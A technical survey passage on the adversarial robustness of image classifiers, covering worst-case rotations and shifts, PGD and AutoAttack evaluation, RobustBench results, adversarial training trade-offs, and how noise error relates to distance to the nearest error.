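These losses are small, but all nine networks were trained against rotations and shifts, so a standard network might lose more. On ImageNet, the grid shifts images 12 pixels at a time, but a one-pixel shift can change the predicted label, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably noticeably below 31.4%. Only a proof can rule out failures at rotations and shifts between the grid points.

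A search can also use its evaluations more cleverly than a fixed grid. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, treat the possible rotations, shifts and changes of scale as a box. Their program, GeoRobust, tests the centre of the box by calculating the margin

ℓ(θ) = F_y(T_θ(x)) − the maximum of F_k(T_θ(x)) over all labels k ≠ y

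where F_k is the network's score for label k, y is the correct label and θ now stands for all the parameters together. A negative margin means that the network has failed. The program then splits the box into thirds and tests the new centres. It keeps splitting the boxes that could contain the lowest margin, either because their centres scored badly or because they are large and unexplored. Unlike a gradient search, it can't stay stuck on one peak, because it eventually returns to every large box.

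### Black corners

Engstrom and colleagues' black-border test showed that losing part of the picture isn't the main cause of the drop. Even with networks trained on bordered pictures, grid accuracy was only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure was about half the accuracy without a border.

When images were shifted but not rotated, adding the border raised accuracy under the worst shift from 66.2% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10, so cropping caused some of the original loss there. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 28.0% with the border, even though the whole picture stayed visible. The ImageNet drop is consistent with Azulay and Weiss's finding that one-pixel shifts change more labels when a small picture sits on a black background.

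Another test on CIFAR-10 filled the gaps left by rotations and shifts with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A network trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black gaps had a grid accuracy of 59.9% with black gaps and 40.6% with mirrored ones. Training with mirrored gaps instead gave 41.5% with black gaps and 54.0% with mirrored ones, so the networks had partly learned to handle a particular filling. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 57.0% and 52.6%, close to the better result in each case.

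### Training on random and worst-case changes

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training pictures at random, within the same limits as the test. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random changes on each training picture and trains on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: grid | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: random | ImageNet: grid |
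|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Standard without random crops | 90.3% | 54.6% | 1.9% | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training with random rotations and shifts raised grid accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every tested combination, by 56 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by ten. Average accuracy under random rotations and shifts rose by 5.2 points there, so a test that used only random changes would have shown a clear improvement. Widening the training range to rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to 13% raised grid accuracy by only one more point.

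Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy on ImageNet by 21.3 points without lowering clean accuracy, though training took about six times as long. Oddly, only random training lowered clean accuracy sharply, even though both methods train on rotated and shifted pictures. Something else may have differed between the two training runs, in which case the advantage of picking the worst of ten would be smaller than 20 points.

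The size of that advantage varies across other comparisons. Yang and colleagues also found worst-of-10 training better on CIFAR-10, with a grid accuracy of 71.2% against 58.3% for training with random changes. But *Beyond Lp Norms*, by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, found the two methods about equally good on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It used a smaller network and an easier task, and it tested 50 random changes per picture, which could miss rare failures that a full grid would catch.

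Another defence, which requires no change to training, applies several random rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5% of the image's size, then returns the label that gets the most votes. For the standard ImageNet network, voting raised grid accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 73.2%. But on MNIST, it lowered the standard network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

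Voting worked best with worst-of-10 training. The best combinations reached grid accuracies of 98.5% on MNIST, 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the network still misclassified about a quarter of the pictures that it got right when they were unaltered.

### Rewarding the same answer

Worst-of-10 training penalises wrong answers on altered pictures. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different answers to the original and altered versions, which they call invariance-inducing regularisation. Training then minimises

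average of [ loss(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)) ]

where x′ is the altered picture, y the correct label and λ the weight of the penalty. D measures how far apart the two outputs are. The most successful versions used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

With worst-of-10 search, this penalty raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.4% to 92.7% on SVHN. A variant that used gradient steps to find x′ reached 78.9% on CIFAR-10. Gradient steps were therefore useful for training, even though they are a poor way to test the trained network, because a network can learn from changes that aren't the worst ones for each picture.

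Networks designed to handle rotation could not replace this training. G-ResNet44 uses copies of its filters turned in 90° steps, so there is no particular reason to expect it to handle an angle such as 17°. With standard training, its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.9%. Adding random rotations to its training raised this to 71.6%, while an ordinary network trained with random changes and the penalty scored 73.5%.

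Another idea is to straighten each picture before classifying it. Yang and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the rotation and shift. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83% to 84% when they subtracted the estimate from the true rotation and shift and applied only the remainder to the original picture. This can't be done in practice, because a classifier receives only the altered picture. When they instead straightened the altered picture by transforming it a second time, grid accuracy was 43% to 45%, because each transformation cuts off more of the picture and adds more black.

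In principle, a classifier can resist rotations without losing clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that if a picture's correct label is the same throughout its transformation set, then the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest clean loss. The proof assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier. In practice, training with the penalty raised clean accuracy slightly on SVHN, where the house numbers are naturally tilted, but lowered it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

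### Resistance to pixel changes doesn't carry over

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training against pixel changes in an ℓ∞ ball helps with rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a grid accuracy of 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for the standard network, but its clean accuracy was 12 percentage points lower. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. It also made the MNIST network much more sensitive to position, lowering accuracy under the worst shift alone from 89.8% to 34.1%.

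Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, show how robustness to small pixel changes can conflict with robustness to rotations and shifts. In their simplified model, an image has one strong feature that usually indicates which of two labels is correct, and many weak features that each favour the correct label only slightly. Small changes to every pixel can reverse the combined evidence of the weak features but hardly affect the strong one, so a classifier that resists these changes must rely on the strong feature. A rotation or shift can hide that feature by moving it among the weak ones.

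If the strong feature can move to N positions, they prove that every classifier satisfies

½ (error under pixel changes + error under rotations and shifts) ≥ ½ − O(1/√N)

where the last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. Guessing gives an error of ½, so for large N no classifier does much better than guessing on the two tests together. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

The conflict is milder for real images, which have many useful features. When Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against both kinds of change, the error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than for networks trained against one kind. Sehwag and colleagues found a smaller effect on their ten-class subset, where adding ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy under other transformations by 1 to 5 points. Without ℓ∞ training, their network resisted rotations, noise and weather effects but had 0% accuracy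 under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2/255, which changes pixel values by at most two brightness steps.

### Twenty-four kinds of change

Sehwag and colleagues extended the worst-of-k test to 24 transformations, including rotation, noise, blur, brightness and fog. For each transformation, they tried 50 random settings on every image. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without random changes had a clean accuracy of 68.4%, but its accuracy averaged 21.4% over the 24 tests.

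This average assumes an attacker who must use one given kind of transformation but can choose its settings for each picture. An attacker who could also choose the kind would lower accuracy further. Coarse random noise alone lowered accuracy to as little as 0.1%, so accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than that. The figures exaggerate the weakness of ordinary networks, which, unlike the ones tested, train on random crops. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, leaving out random crops nearly halved grid accuracy on ImageNet.

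Training with one transformation per image, chosen at random from all 24 kinds, raised average accuracy from 21.4% to 50.0% and clean accuracy to 71.8%. The gains depended on which kinds of transformation were used in training. On ImageNet, training on a single kind raised accuracy on others in the same group, such as other geometric changes, by 6 to 20 points on average, but lowered accuracy on kinds in other groups by about a quarter of a point on average.

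### Newer models

No measurement published in 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 775-point grid on current models. The closest broad comparison is from 2023, when Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers. Networks with more parameters tended to be more robust to the worst combinations of transformations, and adding layers seemed to help more than widening them.

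For shifts alone, Michaeli and Soudry tested all 169 circular shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. Accuracy for the XCiT-Small transformer fell from 82.0% on clean images to 70.9% under the worst shift. Their rebuilt version fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but training it took 487 hours instead of 69.

Shifman and Weiss measured how often the predicted label stays the same under realistic, non-circular shifts. The table shows this rate, rather than accuracy, for random and worst-case shifts.

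| Model | Worst shift, size 1 pixel | Random shift, size 9 pixels | Worst shift, size 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

DINOv2 was trained on a very large image collection, yet the worst nine-pixel shift for each image changes 16% of its predicted labels, compared with 4% for a random shift of that size. OpenCLIP was also trained on web-scale data but was less stable than ResNet-50, so a large training set doesn't by itself remove the problem. Shifman and Weiss's crop-selection method raised the share of DINOv2's labels that stay the same under the worst nine-pixel shift from 84% to 89%.

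More recent work often reports accuracy separately for each kind of transformation. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a ConvNeXt-B with a clean accuracy of 83.8% scores between 75.4% and 80.0% under crops, rotations, affine warps and changes of scale. Its accuracy is at most 75.4% when the worst of these changes is chosen for each image, but these figures don't show how much lower it is.

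## How do attacks on pixel values differ from fixed noise?

A rotation combined with a shift has three parameters, so Engstrom and colleagues could try 775 combinations on every image. A pattern added to a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 parameters, one for each pixel value. Even if each value could only go up or down by 8/255, there would be 2³⁰⁷² patterns to try. Attackers therefore follow the gradient, which works far better on pixel values than on rotations. The standard test assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's design and weights and can calculate its gradients.

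### Projected gradient descent

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker wants the pattern δ that solves

maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is again the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for an approximate solution. For an ℓ∞ ball, it works as follows:

1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point in the ball.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss.
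3. Move every entry of δ by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Clip each entry to between −ε and ε, and each altered pixel value to between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2, typically 20 to 100 times.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δ), y ) ) ]

where Π stands for the clipping, or projection. The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the altered image. A targeted attack aims for one particular label instead, by lowering the loss for that label. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use 20 steps of this version.

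### Aligned signs and random signs

A linear classifier shows why the direction of a change matters so much. Suppose it chooses between two labels by calculating g(x) = w·x + b, and is right about an image whenever g is positive. Adding δ changes the score by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. The attacker can make every term negative by setting δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), which lowers the score by

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

If the signs are random instead, most of the terms cancel. The average change is zero and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂.

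With 3,072 weights, each either 1 or −1, and ε = 8/255, the aligned pattern lowers the score by 96.4, while a random one typically changes it by 1.7. An image with a score of 20 therefore fails under the aligned pattern, but the chance that random signs would make it fail is less than one in 10²⁸. Both patterns change every pixel value by eight brightness steps, so they have the same size under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Random signs would typically move the score by 96 only if each value changed by about 443 steps, which is more than the full brightness range of 255.

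The ratio between the two effects is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The ratio is smaller if a few weights dominate, and it would be 1 for a classifier that used only one pixel value.

Neural networks are often roughly linear over small distances. Jung and Szyller use the same formula to guess which images are easy to attack. They subtract ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ from the margin m(x), which is the correct label's score minus the runner-up's. PGD needs many steps because the gradient changes as the pixel values change.

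### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

PGD can miss errors, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound can be loose even for a well-known attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one of its CIFAR-10 networks had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks.

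Occasionally a proof shows how tight the bound is. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy, so its worst-case accuracy lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and nobody has comparable proofs for the leading networks.

The bound becomes useless when a defence stops the search from finding errors that still exist. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, 17 brightness steps apart, before passing the image to the linear classifier above. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, and accuracy under attack looks as high as clean accuracy. The classifier is no safer, because changing the pixel values by eight steps pushes about 8 in 17 of them over a rounding threshold.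 Each of those moves by 17 steps, so the average change is still eight steps.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by calculating the gradient as if that step weren't there. This is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. If a defence instead adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Attacks designed to defeat a particular defence are called adaptive attacks.

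Stronger attacks have overturned many published results. Croce and colleagues report that researchers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but a 2020 study led by Florian Tramèr still broke many of those defences with better adaptive attacks. In the RobustBench table, four defences from 2019 and 2020 have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but accuracies between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

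### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two testers may design different ones. AutoAttack is a standard alternative that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous ones:

- PGD with automatically adjusted steps, using the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The same search with a loss based on a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the network's outputs grow by a common factor. Very large outputs can otherwise make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
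- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only the network's outputs, so hidden gradients don't stop it.

In a demonstration on 50 images, Croce and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network still classified 29 correctly after ordinary PGD, 27 after AutoAttack's first search and 26 after its second.

Comparing the attacks can also expose a faulty test. An attacker with access to gradients should do at least as well as one without, so if Square Attack finds many errors that the gradient searches missed, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues noticed this with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than ten points, to 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

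For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the exact attack procedure matters much less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which raises the reported accuracies by only about half a percentage point. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that found more errors than AutoAttack on every robust network tested, but on the leading CIFAR-100 network it lowered the robust accuracy listed by RobustBench only from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

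AutoAttack had more difficulty with a defence called MeanSparse, which modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench lists the results with and without BPDA, and the last row comes from its CIFAR-100 table.

| Network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best attack known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
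| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse improves each of the three networks by one to two points under AutoAttack, but all three modified networks do worse than the originals under the adaptive attack. Most reported gains from new defences are about this size, so testing with a standard attack alone isn't enough to tell whether they are real.

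### Adversarial training and the RobustBench tables

The leading defences all rely on adversarial training, which puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. For each batch of training images, the developer runs a short attack on the current network and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. This is expensive because every attack step needs its own gradient calculation. One-step attacks are cheaper, but they can lead to what researchers call catastrophic overfitting. As *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes it, clean accuracy stays high while accuracy under stronger attacks falls almost to zero.

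Croce and colleagues accept a defence onto the attack leaderboards only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it gives the same output every time and it doesn't solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules exclude some legitimate defences, including the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which have guarantees but use randomness. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard, but prefer that to listing scores they can't trust. They rerun AutoAttack on each submitted network and rank networks by the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has produced.

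The project lists corruption results in separate tables, and those tests use neither an attacker nor AutoAttack. The table below gives the top scores among the project's downloadable models as of May 2026.

| Test | Year of leading method | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's score | Standard network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 0% |
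| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% | not listed |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 2021 | 96.56% | 92.78% | 73.46% |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 2022 | 81.38% | 67.55% | 39.48% |

The standard networks keep much of their accuracy on corrupted images but none under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports the same pattern across a wide range of models, with AutoAttack pushing nearly all those without adversarial training below 10%. Therefore, only the corruption tables can rank standard networks.

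These leaders aren't always the best existing models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Small gaps in the ImageNet table also mean little, because its scores are based on only 5,000 images. The leader's 0.12-point advantage over the next model is a difference of six images.

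### Other radii

The choice of radius can also change which network looks better. RobustBench lists MixedNUTS, a combination of two CIFAR-10 networks, at 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under attack at radius 8/255. The leader in the table above has 93.68% and 73.71%. Clean accuracy is accuracy under attack at radius zero, so MixedNUTS is more accurate at very small radii, but the leader overtakes it somewhere before 8/255.

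Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore measure accuracy at every radius. Their attacks look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest one found, then

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε

gives the whole curve. An attack can make d(x) too large but never too small, so the curve is again an upper bound. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest d(x) for each image tightens it. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images each. They allowed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

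With the largest allowance, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for ℓ1 (the sum of all changes), on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. They scored each method by how close its curve came to the best combined result of all their attacks, which counted as 100%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on these networks, and the new combination never improved on it by a full point. The gain was larger under ℓ2, reaching 4.7 points on one ImageNet network. AutoAttack was therefore already a good test for ℓ∞ balls, the most common choice in the field, at least compared with the attacks in this pool.

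Changing the radius affected the rankings more. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five under ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair whose ℓ∞ curves cross above the standard radius, so most of the ℓ∞ reordering must happen at smaller radii, where clean accuracy has more influence on the ranking.

### The easiest images to attack

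An accuracy of 73.71% under attack doesn't show how small a perturbation is enough to change the classifier's answers on the other 26.29% of images. Some may fail at 1/255 and others only at 8/255. The curve ρ(ε) shows these differences for ordinary test images. Jung and Szyller instead deliberately create difficult cases, which they call canaries.

They choose training images that should be easy to attack and replace each correct label with the network's second choice. A cat picture might now be labeled "dog". They then run adversarial training as usual. If the finished network has learned the wrong label, they search for a small change to the picture that makes the network classify it as a cat again.

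When canaries made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, an ordinary attack with a radius of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The search restored the original label for 91.10% of the canaries that the network had learned, so the average clearly understated how fragile some predictions were.

But Jung and Szyller created those predictions deliberately by mislabelling training images. A picture of a cat has features that support the label "cat", so pushing a network back to the right answer should be easier than pushing it to a wrong one. The 91.10% figure therefore applies more to mislabelled training images than to the easiest images in a normal test set. The attack curve is better evidence about those easy images because it requires no false labels.

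### What robust networks give up

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and papers seldom state by how much. *VanillaBench* compares 186 networks from the attack leaderboards with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks' clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower for ℓ∞ defences and 3.5 points lower for ℓ2 defences. The average gap is 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 if only networks of exactly the same design are compared.

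It also reports much larger gaps, up to 29.5 points, between the robust networks and the best ordinary classifier of any design. That comparison is reasonable for a buyer who could use either, but it doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of differences in network design and training data.

The averages include networks from as early as 2018, and newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. The current leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's standard network, but that still means 21% more errors on clean images. The leader is also much larger and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, so the comparison understates how much clean accuracy was lost to robustness.

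### Fixed tests and attacks compared

| | Fixed noise or corruption | Attack in a norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Same alterations for every classifier | New search for each classifier and image |
| Knowledge needed | Predicted labels | Usually the weights and gradients |
| Size on ImageNet | Noise with a standard deviation of 20 to 97 brightness steps in ImageNet-C | At most 4 steps per pixel value |
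| Cost per image | 75 runs for all of ImageNet-C | Up to 7,566 forward and backward passes for AutoAttack |
| Reproducibility | Everyone can use the same stored files | Scores vary slightly with random starts and can fall when someone finds a better attack |

Attacks can do more damage than noise with much smaller changes to the image. Maheshwari's ResNet-50 still classified 68.2% of ImageNet correctly under noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness steps. In ℓ2 length, that noise is more than six times as large as the largest pattern in the 4/255 ball, yet an attack confined to this ball reduces a standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%. These results don't show whether networks that cope better with noise also cope better with attacks.

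The number of passes per image comes from Scionis and colleagues and is a maximum, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it finds an error. At that maximum, testing 5,000 ImageNet images would take about 38 million passes, ten times as many as all 3.75 million ImageNet-C images need.

An attack fits its pixel changes to the weights of one network, so a stored set of attacked images is a less demanding test than the attack itself. Another network may classify those images correctly but fail on images made for its own weights. Images made for one network can still be useful for testing another. A defence based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but attack images made for its underlying network lowered this to 64.20%, according to RobustBench.

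### Do norm balls matter outside the laboratory?

Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to a norm ball. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) cites advertisers who alter ads to evade ad blockers, and researchers who fooled classifiers with patches on stop signs and patterned spectacle frames. A patch changes a few pixels by large amounts, so it lies far outside the usual ℓ∞ ball.

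Croce and colleagues partly accept the criticism, calling resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for an attacker who can edit an image file, because they could always choose a change within the norm bound. It is less clear for someone with only a sticker and a street sign, who can't control each pixel in the camera's image. Croce and colleagues also argue that norm-bounded training has other benefits, such as features that are easier to interpret and reuse for new tasks. These benefits may justify the training, but they don't make the test a better model of a real attacker.

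Norm balls are also practical because they can be defined in one line and, at small radii, nobody needs to check whether the correct label has changed. Wider sets require more judgement. Kang and colleagues built attacks that optimise fog, snow, JPEG compression and other effects for each image, and had to choose strengths for each attack separately. In their snow attack, light, well-placed snowflakes did more damage than heavy random snowfall, so an adaptive search makes a large difference outside norm balls too.

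### Robustness to other attacks

If adversarial training in a norm ball protected networks against other attacks as well, the objection would matter less. Kang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. For each attack A, they scored a network by

UAR(A) = 100 × (its accuracy under A, summed over six strengths) / (the best accuracy from training against A, summed over the same strengths)

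A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks were trained against: ℓ1, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise.

| ℓ∞ training radius, in brightness steps | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
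| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Some protection carries over to other attacks. Training at a radius of four steps triples the mean score on those attacks to 42.3, though that is still less than half of what training for each attack would achieve. Beyond that radius, the network improves against ℓ∞ attacks but gets worse against the other attacks, so someone who looked only at the ℓ∞ scores would choose a radius of 16. Training in ℓ2 balls worked better, with a mean score of up to 50.7.

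*Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the same project, warns that testing too narrow a range of attack strengths can reverse the conclusion. One network trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist weak elastic warping well, but failed when Kang and colleagues made the warping stronger.

Training against attacks can make a network worse at classifying images with fog. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest random fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for a standard network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. They note that adversarial training helps on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, so fog is an exception, though a serious one for carmakers. Engstrom and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training also doesn't protect networks against the worst rotations and shifts.

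Adversarial training with larger models and datasets may protect against more kinds of image changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* trained a billion-parameter model using only ℓ∞ attacks, yet raised the best accuracy of ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 points under ℓ1 attacks. Both of these attacks still keep the perturbation within a norm ball, so it is uncertain how far the gains extend to snow, stickers or rotations.

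## Does accuracy in random noise predict resistance to attack?

An attack can make a network fail with a far smaller change than random noise would require, but both failures could have the same cause. Ford and colleagues argued this in 2019 (later versions of their paper list Justin Gilmer first), based on a formula that links the error rate in Gaussian noise to the distance of the nearest error. The formula alone doesn't show that real networks with better noise accuracy also resist attacks better. Testing that requires comparing many networks. Even a strong correlation wouldn't justify replacing one test with the other, because any given network might be an exception.

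### The distance to a flat boundary

Take the linear classifier from the previous section, which is right about an image x whenever g(x) = w·x + b is positive. Its errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, by ‖w‖₂ per unit of distance, so the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of

d = g(x) / ‖w‖₂

Now add Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The score changes by w·z, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The classifier fails when this change is below −g(x), which happens with probability

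μ = Φ( −g(x) / (σ‖w‖₂) ) = Φ( −d/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise therefore exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. In Ford and colleagues' example, the classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. The noise has a typical length of σ√n for n pixel values, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is thus 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, even though the classifier is right on about 99% of those copies.

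Noise with σ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 25.5 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, but if all the weights have the same magnitude, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing each pixel value by about one step.

### The role of dimension

The formula for d doesn't include the number of pixel values. That number still matters because the typical length of the noise grows with it, while the distance to the nearest error stays the same. The table assumes a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1.

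| Input | Pixel values | Nearest error | Typical noise length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.23 | 5.54 | 24 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.23 | 38.8 | 167 |

Only the part of the noise that points along w affects the score, and its typical size is σ regardless of the number of pixels. An attacker puts the whole change along w.

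The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as noise accuracy improves. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48. For the nearest error to lie beyond 0.5, the ℓ2 radius that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to be below 3 in 10 million. A few thousand noisy copies of an image are too few to distinguish that rate from one in 100,000.

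*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar contrast in linear regression, where the task is to predict a number. If the tester tolerates any fixed share of failures, however small, the gap between ordinary performance and performance under random changes vanishes as the dimension grows, but the gap for worst-case changes does not.

The formula uses the error rate for a single image, so accuracy over a whole test set isn't enough to apply it. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1, Ford and colleagues found that about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. If the boundary were flat, each of these images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

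### Noisy images and clean ones

Real networks have curved boundaries, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for errors of any shape. Let E be the set of all errors, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of one image falls in E. Then for every distance ε,

P( a noisy copy lies within ε of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

If μ is below ½, setting ε to −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0), which is ½, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. This is the same distance as in the half-space formula, and with 1% errors at σ = 0.1 it is 0.23. For a given μ and σ, no arrangement of the errors gives a larger median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error than a half-space does.

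The inequality gives no such bound for the clean image. Suppose a classifier misclassifies exactly the points more than 5.71 away from a CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, the noisy copies lie in a thin shell about 5.54 from the image, and 1% of them fall beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from the nearest error, while the clean image is 5.71 from it.

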